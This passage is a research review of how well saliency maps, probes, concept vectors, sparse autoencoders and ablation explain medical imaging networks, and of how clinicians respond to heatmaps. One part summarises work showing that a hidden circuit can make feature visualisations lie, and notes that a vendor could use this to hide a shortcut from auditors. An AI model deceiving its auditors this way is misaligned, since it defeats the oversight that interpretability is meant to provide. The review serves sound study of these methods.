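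Different maps can both be right if the networks rely on different cues. Poudel and Veksler conclude that their three lung CT networks reached the same diagnoses through different visual reasoning, because the networks' outputs had correlations of about 0.99 while their LIME maps had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.25. They may be right, but LIME uses random samples, so even two maps of the same network can differ. They did not measure how much of the disagreement comes from this sampling.

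Whatever the cause, a hospital that updates its software could see the colours move on an old X-ray although the diagnosis stays the same.

The reverse problem also occurs: a map can stay the same when the network's diagnosis changes. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) altered chest X-rays so subtly that experts correctly identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time. Changes in the prediction and the map were only weakly correlated, and a prediction could change without affecting the map. An unchanged map therefore does not guarantee that the network is still making the same decision, although ordinary X-rays may rarely contain such alterations.

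### How maps helped to find shortcuts

A map can help a developer find shortcuts even if it does not outline the disease precisely. The developer only needs a hint that the network is using something other than the disease, and can then test that suspicion.

An early and influential example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, and the NIH, where 1.2% were. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached 0.931 on their combined test images, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. It reached 0.815 on images from Indiana.

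The researchers then trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites. Its activation heatmaps were bright over the corners of the film, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. Because these heatmaps came from the hospital network, they showed which cues could identify the hospital but could not establish that the pneumonia network used them.

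Zech and colleagues provided that evidence in a separate experiment. They assembled training sets with 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and the NIH, varying only how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the network did about equally well on new images from those hospitals (0.739) and on images from Indiana (0.732). When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, performance rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. The network had learned to use the hospital as a cue for pneumonia, and that cue was useless in Indiana.

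Within Mount Sinai, another network distinguished X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this when they looked through the X-rays themselves.

Maps contributed more directly in DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). The researchers trained networks in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors, with positive X-rays collected mostly from scientific publications and negative ones from the NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. These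 maps came from Expected Gradients, which scores input pixels by comparing the image with many reference images, so the success can't be credited to activation heatmaps.

DeGrave and colleagues used the maps to form hypotheses, which they tested by editing X-rays. In one pair, they swapped the side markers between the positive and negative images. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size showed that changes this large were very unlikely to come from the editing alone. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, and the predicted odds again rose sharply.

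They also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the borders of the image. These changes supported the maps using a method that does not depend on them.

DeGrave and colleagues make a good argument for looking inside a network even when it passes a test at another hospital. If men have COVID-19 more often than women at both hospitals, for example, a network that detects the patient's sex will seem to detect some of the disease at both. Similarly, a network that detects chest drains may do well at every hospital where most patients with a collapsed lung already have one, then fail in an emergency department where they do not. A map could reveal that the network relies on the drain, even if its accuracy stays high at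 a second hospital.

### When nobody knows what to look for

In both cases the researchers had a reason to suspect the source of the images, but developers often have no such clue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children before puberty in a training set, and the network learned to estimate bone age from the tag. In others, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background.

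They counted a network as relying on a shortcut only if adding the shortcut to other images moved more than 85% of the predictions to the associated class. They counted a network as clean only if that figure was below 10% for every shortcut and class. They then compared the two networks' maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The table gives the structural similarity for images that contained the tag.

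| Method | Hand: relies on tag | Hand: clean network | Knee: relies on tag | Knee: clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The maps highlighted the tag when a network relied on it, but they also highlighted it for networks that ignored it. With SmoothGrad on knee X-rays, there was almost no difference between the two cases. A developer who sees a highlighted tag therefore has reason to test the network, but not yet to reject it. The methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

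An unknown shortcut is even harder to detect, because the developer may happen to look only at images without it. On untagged images, the maps of the tag-reliant and clean networks had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.39 for three of the methods on the two X-ray tasks. Guided Backpropagation's maps were more alike, at 0.75 for hands and 0.66 for knees. The larger differences are visible, but they would not alert the developer, who has no clean network for comparison, and Arun and colleagues found similarities as low as 0.18 even between two networks trained in the same way.

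Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a network that identifies dog breeds. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating for a network with a shortcut was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. The median was still 3 when the researchers told participants about possible shortcuts.

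However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations and argues that some of them may detect unknown shortcuts. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, trains a small network on images with a marker planted in one corner. The Grad-CAM map peaked on the marker in 100% of marked images and on the same corner in 92% of unmarked images, which might lead a developer to ask why an empty corner matters. But real X-rays have more competing structures than this toy example, and the textbook warns that the tools work only "if you know to check".

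Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, so their figures do not show how well it would pick out a hospital tag. Its coarse grid could locate a marker in an otherwise empty corner, as in the textbook, but might blur a small tag into the anatomy next to it.

### Better-placed maps and better predictions

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, found little support in medical images for the assumption they began with. They had assumed that if a network fails at a new hospital because it relies on the wrong parts of an image, correcting which parts it relies on would make it more accurate there.

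In one experiment, the researchers trained networks to detect pneumonia from X-rays taken either front to back or back to front. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia cases were X-rayed from one direction. The test data reversed the pattern, so a network that had learned the direction instead of the disease would do worse than guessing. The researchers then tried several ways of training a network to ignore everything outside the area that experts had marked. The table shows ordinary training and two of these methods. Overlap is measured on maps of the plain gradient.

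| Training method | AUROC on reversed data | Overlap with the pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| ActDiff, which penalises changes in hidden activations when the background is scrambled | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask, which penalises gradients outside the marked area | 0.49 | 0.17 |

GradMask had the best-placed maps but predicted no better than guessing. ActDiff greatly improved the predictions, while its maps were no better placed than those from ordinary training. A developer who chose between these networks by their maps would have picked the one with worse predictions.

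The maps did contain some information. Averaged over 500 X-rays, the ordinary network's maps put more weight on the shoulders and abdomen when the training data contained the false pattern. But seeing this required a comparison with a second network trained without the pattern. In another experiment, on enlarged hearts, two of the methods improved both the maps and the predictions.

Viviano and colleagues used small datasets and extreme correlations, and they did not test Grad-CAM. Their results are therefore better evidence against relying on a map's location in general than against any particular use of Grad-CAM. They suggest that the misleading cue may lie inside the marked area as well as outside it, an explanation that would apply to any heatmap.

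### Why a map on the disease proves so little

The hospital maps made by Zech and colleagues show how common this problem could be. They divided each NIH X-ray into 49 cells and found that, on average, any one of 36 cells was enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The metal token was the most conspicuous cue, but differences in image processing or compression can affect the whole film, including the lungs. A pneumonia network could therefore recognise the hospital from the lungs themselves, and its heatmap would still highlight the lungs, where a radiologist would expect it to.

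*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found cues of this kind in COVIDx, a widely available collection of COVID-19 X-rays. The researchers built networks that each respond to a single image property, such as sharpness or contrast, and checked whether they could separate positive from negative cases. The networks could do so in COVIDx, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method tests the data before anyone draws a heatmap, and it works for cues with no particular location.

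Other shortcuts may be invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists scanner manufacturers, skin markings and chest drains among the known shortcuts. It also lists the patient's age, sex and race, which networks can sometimes infer from cues that are not obvious to humans. Even if a map correctly highlighted such a cue, a radiologist might see only normal tissue under the colour.

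A map that is bright far from the disease is more informative, because it can point to a wrong cue that a developer can remove. But it doesn't prove that the network relies on a wrong cue. The clean networks in the tag experiment also produced such maps, and Grad-CAM can colour areas that have no effect on the score. Some distant regions are also medically relevant, since an enlarged heart can help explain fluid in the lungs. To test whether a bright corner matters, a developer can edit it and see whether the score changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

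A heatmap that highlights the disease, by contrast, gives the developer nothing specific to test, because the network could be using the disease, a drain beside it, or the sharpness of the whole image.

### Looking for patterns across many maps

Recent work examines heatmaps in bulk to try to make them more useful for finding shortcuts. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that maps have exposed visible shortcuts, but that experts have to review large sets of maps by hand. Rare shortcuts are especially easy to miss. If a marker misleads a network in 1 of every 200 X-rays, it can lower accuracy by at most half a percentage point, and a developer who inspects 50 maps has about a 22% chance of seeing at least one of those X-rays.

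*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines saliency maps with a program that divides each image into named or recurring segments, then summarises how much each kind of segment matters across a dataset. In tests, this revealed reliance on shortcuts that had little effect on accuracy, so an ordinary performance test could have missed them.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) deals with cues that are unknown and vary from image to image. It uses maps to propose regions, then intervenes on those regions inside a trained network, without retraining it, and checks whether performance changes. RoentMod edits chest X-rays with a generative model to show developers how a diagnostic network responds to a controlled change. Both approaches measure what the network does, rather than relying on someone to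 judge whether the colours look right.

Bulk analysis still works only if the cue has a location in the image. A table of segments might show that a network gives too much weight to side markers, but it has no row for contrast or sharpness, so it would probably miss the shortcuts in COVIDx.

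## Can hidden activations be tested instead of looked at?

Researchers can test hidden activations by checking whether a hidden layer contains information about a chosen concept, such as a chest drain, then changing that information to see whether the diagnosis changes. This also works for cues with no location, such as the sharpness of the whole image, which a heatmap cannot single out. The best of these experiments give good evidence about what a medical network uses, but researchers do not yet seem to have tested whether such experiments help clinicians or patients.

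### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from a network's activations. To build one for chest drains, a researcher runs labelled X-rays through the trained network and records the activations h of one layer. The researcher then fits weights u and a constant c so that

P(drain) = σ(u · h + c)

Here u · h is the weighted sum of the activations, and σ is the sigmoid function. The network doesn't change. If the probe works on new X-rays, the layer contains information about drains. If it fails, the information may be missing or in a form too complex for the probe, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

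A successful probe does not show that the diagnosis depends on drains. Suppose two networks have the same two activations in their last hidden layer. The first is 1 if the X-ray shows the edge of a collapsed lung, and the second is 1 if it shows a drain. Each is otherwise 0. Network A's score for a collapsed lung is the first activation alone, while network B's is the sum of the two.

A probe detects drains perfectly in both networks by using the second activation. But when the second activation is set to zero for an X-ray with both a collapsed lung and a drain, A's score stays at 1, while B's falls from 2 to 1. Only B's score depends on the drain, and the probe can't show this because it doesn't test how each network computes its score.

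This distinction matters for claims about race. In an earlier study, researchers took networks trained to detect disease on chest X-rays and replaced the last layer with one trained to predict the patient's race. The new layer could predict race, and they concluded that such networks are likely to use racial cues in their decisions. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, argue that this doesn't follow, because the new layer learns its own weights and the original layer may give the same information no weight. They consider a positive result necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses race.

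A probe can also detect something other than the concept it is named after. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe for collapsed lungs in MedGemma-4B had an AUROC of 0.819. When the positive cases were limited to the 92 without a visible drain, the AUROC fell to 0.631. For another medical model, Lingshu-7B, it fell from 0.786 to 0.598. The small number of cases may explain some of the drop, but much of what the probes detected was probably the drain.

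### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, connect the concept to the network's output. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), has five steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept, and random images for comparison.
2. Record one layer's activations for both sets and train a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector v has length 1 and points from the random images towards the concept, at right angles to the classifier's boundary.
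3. For each image of the chosen class, calculate the directional derivative S = ∇z · v. This is the rate at which the class score z changes as the activations move slightly in the direction v.
4. Calculate the TCAV score, which is the share of these images for which S is positive.
5. Repeat with new random images, typically 500 times, and reject the concept unless the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

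The last step is needed because any set of images produces a vector, even a meaningless one.

In the example, a vector for drains alone is (0, 1). The derivative is 0 for network A and 1 for network B, so TCAV distinguishes the two networks. But suppose every drain image also shows a collapsed lung, and the comparison images show neither. A standard linear classifier would then weight both activations equally, giving v = (0.71, 0.71). Network A's derivative would be 0.71 for every image and its TCAV score would be 1, even though the network's output doesn't depend on drains.

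Changing the random images would not reveal this error, because the vector would be the same each time. Comparing collapsed lungs that have drains with collapsed lungs that don't would restore the vector (0, 1). Kim and colleagues call the result a relative concept vector, and it seems essential in medicine, where diseases and their treatments often appear together.

The TCAV score also ignores the size of the derivative. In a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient at the final feature maps is the same for every image. Any concept vector at that layer therefore gets a score of exactly 0 or 1, however weak its effect. Developers should report the derivative as well.

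Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the scores were high for signs that doctors use at that grade and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade. This was consistent with the network's known tendency to misgrade grade 1 eyes, often as 2. The doctor they consulted wanted the network to give the sign less weight. Correcting the network and checking whether the errors stopped would have provided stronger evidence, but they did not do this.

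They also compared TCAV with saliency maps in an experiment with a known answer. They trained networks on photographs with captions that sometimes named the object, then used photographs without captions to find out whether each network relied on the image or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people using saliency maps identified the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

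Someone still has to choose each concept and find examples of it. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) notes that this is hard in medical imaging, where labelling usually takes an expert. A hospital that tests only for drains and side markers will not learn whether the network relies on some other cue.

### Ablation and patching

The most direct test is to change the activations and run the rest of the network. In ablation, researchers set an activation to zero or to its average, as with the drain activation above. In patching, they copy an activation from one image into the calculation for another. Copying the second activation from an X-ray with a drain into the calculation for a healthy chest without a drain leaves network A's score at 0 but raises network B's to 1.

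These experiments often lead to different conclusions from probes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) examined a language model in which probes found information about the relation between two phrases in nearly every location tested. Swapping activations between inputs showed that only a few of these locations affected the output through that information. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes similar results from experiments that remove information from a model. A property that a probe detects well may matter little for the task.

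Removing a concept cleanly is difficult. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) explains that some of the information may remain, or the removal may damage related information. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), researchers erased demographic information from chest X-ray activations with a method that removes only linear information, and more flexible probes could still recover some of it. If the network has several more layers, they might recover it too, so an unchanged diagnosis would not prove that the network ignores the patient's race.

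A changed diagnosis can be ambiguous too. If a disease is more common in older people, erasing age from the activations may also erase real signs of the disease. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) addresses this by matching patients for age, so that age no longer helps predict the disease. If erasing age still lowered accuracy among the matched patients, that would suggest the erasure had removed something medically useful.

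### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so changing it may not test any one concept. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that tries to separate the concepts without labels. It turns a layer's activations a into a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from the features. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, use this version:

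f = max(0, W(a − d) + e)

â = Df + d

Training adjusts W, D, d and e to minimise

‖â − a‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose a layer's activations are (2, 2). The autoencoder could represent them with two features, one for each unit, at a total strength of 4, or with one feature in the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), at a strength of about 2.8. Training penalises total strength, so it favours the single feature if this combination is common. Researchers hope that such directions correspond to concepts a doctor would recognise.

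Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) found in *MedSAE* that the features of a chest X-ray model were more interpretable than its original units. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports that ten features recovered 87.8% of the full activations' performance.

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger audit with less encouraging results. It examined 16,384 features in MAIRA-2, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. A language model wrote a description of nearly every feature, and the researchers tested how well each description predicted when the feature would be active. Only 1.8% of the features scored above 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 46% scored below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The language model was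 given only text, so it may have missed features that respond to the images.

Bouzid and colleagues then strengthened individual features while MAIRA-2 wrote 7,906 reports. Unintended changes were more common than intended ones. Even for the best feature, only 11.3% of the reports changed solely in the intended way. One feature was described as being about notifying doctors of findings by telephone, and this description predicted its activity well. Strengthening the feature, however, added a mention of a small collapsed lung to one report. A description can therefore accurately predict when a feature is active but poorly predict how strengthening it changes a report.

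Using a feature to guide retraining can also improve a model's behaviour without improving its explanations. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested a version of MedGemma whose developers had used a sparse autoencoder feature to decide which layers to retrain. The retrained model answered reworded questions more consistently, but its attention maps still did not show which parts of the X-ray mattered.

### Removing named features from a cancer grader

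The most convincing medical use of ablation so far is in prostate cancer. Pathologists grade it by how the tumour's cells and glands are arranged, using patterns 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the most aggressive. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on prostate biopsies. They used pathologists' outlines on 812 tissue samples to link 69 of these features to six named arrangements. A separate network then used all 2,048 features to grade biopsies.

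To test whether the grades depended on the named features, the researchers set one pattern's features to zero and counted how often the network still reported that pattern. For comparison, they did the same with 20 random sets of unnamed features, matched for number and frequency of activation. The table gives the results on 100 slides.

| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in reports of the pattern | Range for random sets |
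|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

This is much better evidence than a heatmap that highlights the right tissue, because it measures the effect on the grade. The removals also did more than disrupt the network. Without the features for well-formed glands, which indicate pattern 3, the network's predictions of pattern 4 rose by 52%, as one would expect if the network had lost its evidence for the milder pattern.

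The comparison with random features is less strict than it looks, because the random sets matched the named features for how often they were active but not for how strongly. The 69 named features make up 3.4% of all features but carry 42% of the activation in typical tumour tissue, so removing them may have taken away more of the network's input than removing the random sets did. About half of the pattern 4 reports also remained after the named features were removed, so a map of those features leaves out much of the evidence for that pattern.

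The features' names are also imprecise. Removing the five features named for comedonecrosis, an area of dead tissue inside a tumour gland, reduced reports of pattern 5 by 65%, but only one of the five was more strongly associated with comedonecrosis than with the other arrangements. A pathologist who saw the 65% drop might wrongly conclude that the network relied heavily on dead tissue.

Features can change when researchers retrain the autoencoder, even on the same data, so Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated the naming step and compared seven runs, three of them with newly trained autoencoders. Most of the maps were about equally accurate after retraining. The AUROC for locating the named arrangement changed by less than 0.01 for five of the six arrangements, but ranged from 0.719 to 0.860 for comedonecrosis. They did not report whether the removal results were as stable.

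Witte and colleagues used ablation to reduce the influence of a cue that has no location in the image. They digitised 8,141 prostate tissue samples in two ways and trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions using the sparse features. They set the features that best distinguished the versions to zero, then trained another classifier to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. This improved predictions on images prepared or scanned differently from the training images. A hospital could use the same approach to make a network less dependent on its scanner, even if no heatmap had revealed the problem.

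### Pictures of what excites a unit

Feature visualisation again involves looking at pictures, but these show information about the network rather than a patient. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the activation of one unit. If the unit is the score for a class, the result is called a class visualisation.

An activation atlas covers a whole layer. To make one, a program records the layer's activations for many images, arranges them on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together, and divides the map into squares. For each square, it averages the activations and generates an image that would produce that average.

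In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (March 2026) had four pathologists label real and generated tissue images. The table shows how well the pathologists agreed with one another, measured by Fleiss' κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Images | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|
| Real images, nine tissue types | 0.75 |
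| Class visualisations, nine tissue types | 0.31 |
| Atlas, nine tissue types | 0.58 |
| Atlas, a few broad cancer groups | 0.82 |
| Atlas, eleven cancer types | 0.11 |

The pathologists could often recognise broad categories but not fine ones. Yet the network that distinguished the eleven cancer types was right 86% of the time, so an unrecognisable picture doesn't mean the network performs badly. Agreement also measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Gustav and colleagues describe the images as exploratory summaries rather than causal explanations.

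Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues give stronger reasons for caution in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They took a network that classifies everyday photographs and added a small circuit that detects whether the input is a real photograph or a generated visualisation. Given a photograph, an altered unit responds as before, for example to feathers. During visualisation, it responds to something unrelated, such as a doughnut, which then appears in the picture. When they did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A vendor could in principle use the same trick to hide a shortcut from an outside auditor.

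Geirhos and colleagues also found a problem in an unaltered network. They compared the activations produced by a visualisation of a class with those produced by real photographs. Through the first two thirds of the network's layers, the visualisation's activations resembled those for photographs of the same class no more than those for photographs of other classes. The visualisation did activate the final unit, but mostly by a different route from real images.

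They also proved that better pictures cannot solve this in general, because knowing what excites a unit most is little help in predicting its response to anything else. Two units might both respond most strongly to the same picture of a chest drain, while one does not respond to pacemaker wires and the other responds to them almost as strongly. The researchers recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. Ablating the unit could then test whether the diagnosis depends on it.

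### Clinical testing

None of these medical studies measured whether clinicians made better decisions with the method than without it. Kim and colleagues consulted one doctor about their retinal results. The four pathologists in the atlas study labelled pictures but did not use them to diagnose patients. Zafeiriou and colleagues used only existing datasets, but they propose a study in which pathologists would grade biopsies with the maps and the removal test available.

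## What happens when clinicians see the maps?

Clinicians who see heatmaps often say they understand the AI better and trust it more. In the best experiments, though, the AI's prediction alone improved clinicians' accuracy, and adding the maps improved it little or no further. The maps also did not clearly help clinicians reject wrong predictions.

### When more trust helps

Studies of clinicians measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse. Stated trust is the trust clinicians report on a questionnaire, agreement is how often their decisions match the AI's, and accuracy is how often their decisions are right. To find out whether the trust is warranted, researchers also have to check whether clinicians follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is called overreliance or automation bias.

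Suppose an AI flags a disease in 100 patients, and a doctor accepts or rejects each flag. The figures below are invented.

| | Right flags accepted | Wrong flags accepted | Correct decisions if 80 flags are right | Correct decisions if 40 flags are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 80% | 50% | 74 | 62 |
| Map that makes every flag more convincing | 90% | 60% | 80 | 60 |
| Map that helps separate right from wrong flags | 90% | 40% | 84 | 72 |

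If 80 flags are right, the map that makes every flag more convincing raises the number of correct decisions from 74 to 80, but the doctor could also get 80 right by accepting every flag without looking at the X-rays. If only 40 flags are right, the same map makes the doctor less accurate. That case is realistic because roughly half to two thirds of the flags were wrong in the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues.

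If a study measured only how often doctors agree with the network, the worse map would score higher. If 80 flags are right, the doctor accepts 84 flags with the map that makes every flag look convincing and 80 with the map that helps distinguish right flags from wrong ones. An informative experiment therefore has to include wrong predictions and report the results for them separately.

### A model made biased on purpose

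Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran such an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

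Each participant first assessed two patients without AI, then six with an AI's predictions. Three sets of predictions came from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
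|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction alone | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model, with heatmap | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction alone | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as the standard predictions raised it. Adding heatmaps to the biased predictions improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment therefore did not show that heatmaps reduced the harm, although it can't rule out that they undid more than half of it. With the standard predictions, accuracy was 1.5 points higher with heatmaps than without, but the confidence intervals for the two conditions overlap heavily.

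One version of the biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. These maps should have made the bias unusually easy to spot, but in one example some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the map highlighted bones outside the lungs.

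This failure differs from those in the earlier sections because the map correctly showed that the model was using the wrong evidence, but many clinicians did not act on it. Jabbour points out that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A real shortcut could be harder to notice if the cue lay inside the lungs.

### What the map adds to the prediction

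Many studies compare clinicians who have an AI and its heatmaps with clinicians who have neither. These studies can show whether the whole system helps, but not what the heatmaps contribute.

In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) had ten ophthalmologists grade diabetic retinopathy in 1,796 retinal photographs unassisted, with the AI's grades alone, or with the grades and a heatmap. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients, which scores input pixels rather than hidden activations.

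Ophthalmology 360 reports that doctors' accuracy for moderate or worse disease was 79% unassisted, 88% with grades and 89% with grades and heatmaps. These are probably sensitivities, the share of diseased eyes that the doctors caught, because the summary reports specificity separately. On these figures, the grades account for nine of the ten points gained. Ophthalmology 360 also states that grades alone and grades with heatmaps were equally effective in most cases.

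In the study, retina specialists with the AI still did better than either unassisted readers or the model alone. But *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan, 2020) reports that readers who used the assistance were less accurate on patients without the disease. Readers also became more confident, especially when they saw both grades and heatmaps. Their grading time rose at first, then fell as they gained experience.

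*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a later screening system that turns the heatmap into circles around groups of high-scoring pixels. The system shows these explanations only for positive predictions, and the paper cites the extra grading time as a reason. When the AI misses the disease, the grader therefore gets no map that might help to expose the error.

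The largest recent review of such experiments, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), covers 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. In one of the better ones, by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

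The neurosurgeons did respond to the maps, but 31% of the decisions they changed after seeing an explanation got worse. They always saw the map last, so some of the small improvement may have come from looking at the scan again. In a smaller experiment by Natali and colleagues (2023), 16 orthopaedists did no better when coloured saliency maps accompanied the AI's predictions.

Results from clinical practice are mixed. Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave 45 emergency physicians predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for X-rays of patients with possible COVID-19. According to the review by Ud Din and colleagues, the physicians did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was accurate. In a 2025 study of narrowed neck arteries, an explainable system improved grading at three centres, but the review does not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's grade.

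### Looking at the map when the AI is wrong

A map can help a doctor catch an error only if the doctor looks at it critically. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked physicians' eyes while they treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each patient, the physicians examined a mannequin, reviewed data and prescribed fluids and drugs for the next hour. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

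The advice in that experiment concerned treatment rather than images. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) tested heatmaps on mammograms, where radiologists may look at them more carefully because they lie on the image being read. Across 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, the heatmaps did not reduce overreliance on incorrect suggestions, and adding numerical attributes did not help. The researchers designed the explanations by hand, so the experiment shows how radiologists react to such displays, not how well any particular algorithm works.

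A much smaller study by Bergomi and colleagues (2025) tested ten clinicians with several kinds of explanation. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues report that the clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, but they apply this figure once to the AI's predictions in general and once to deliberately misclassified cases. The figure would be alarming if it covers only wrong predictions, but following 86% of all predictions could be sensible if most were right.

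### What clinicians say about explanations

Surveys usually give more favourable results than experiments on decisions. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* found seven medical imaging studies of stated trust. Explanations were associated with more trust in four, had little or no effect in two, and had an unclear effect in one. In one of the surveys, about 70% of pathologists and neuropathologists agreed that the explanations had increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed.

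Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, which covers 31 studies across medicine. Explanations generally increased clinicians' trust and their confidence in their diagnoses, but often made the work more mentally demanding. Most of the studies had fewer than 25 clinicians.

Trust is worth measuring because a system that nobody uses cannot help patients. If clinicians wrongly distrust an accurate system, an explanation that persuades them to use it could improve care. But the same kind of explanation would be just as likely to persuade them to use an inaccurate system, unless it also helped them recognise the system's errors.

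Clinicians can also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. One experiment in the 51-study review tested 27 ophthalmologists on six types of AI output and found that they often overestimated their understanding. Questionnaires are therefore weaker evidence, even for the modest claim that a map helps people understand the AI.

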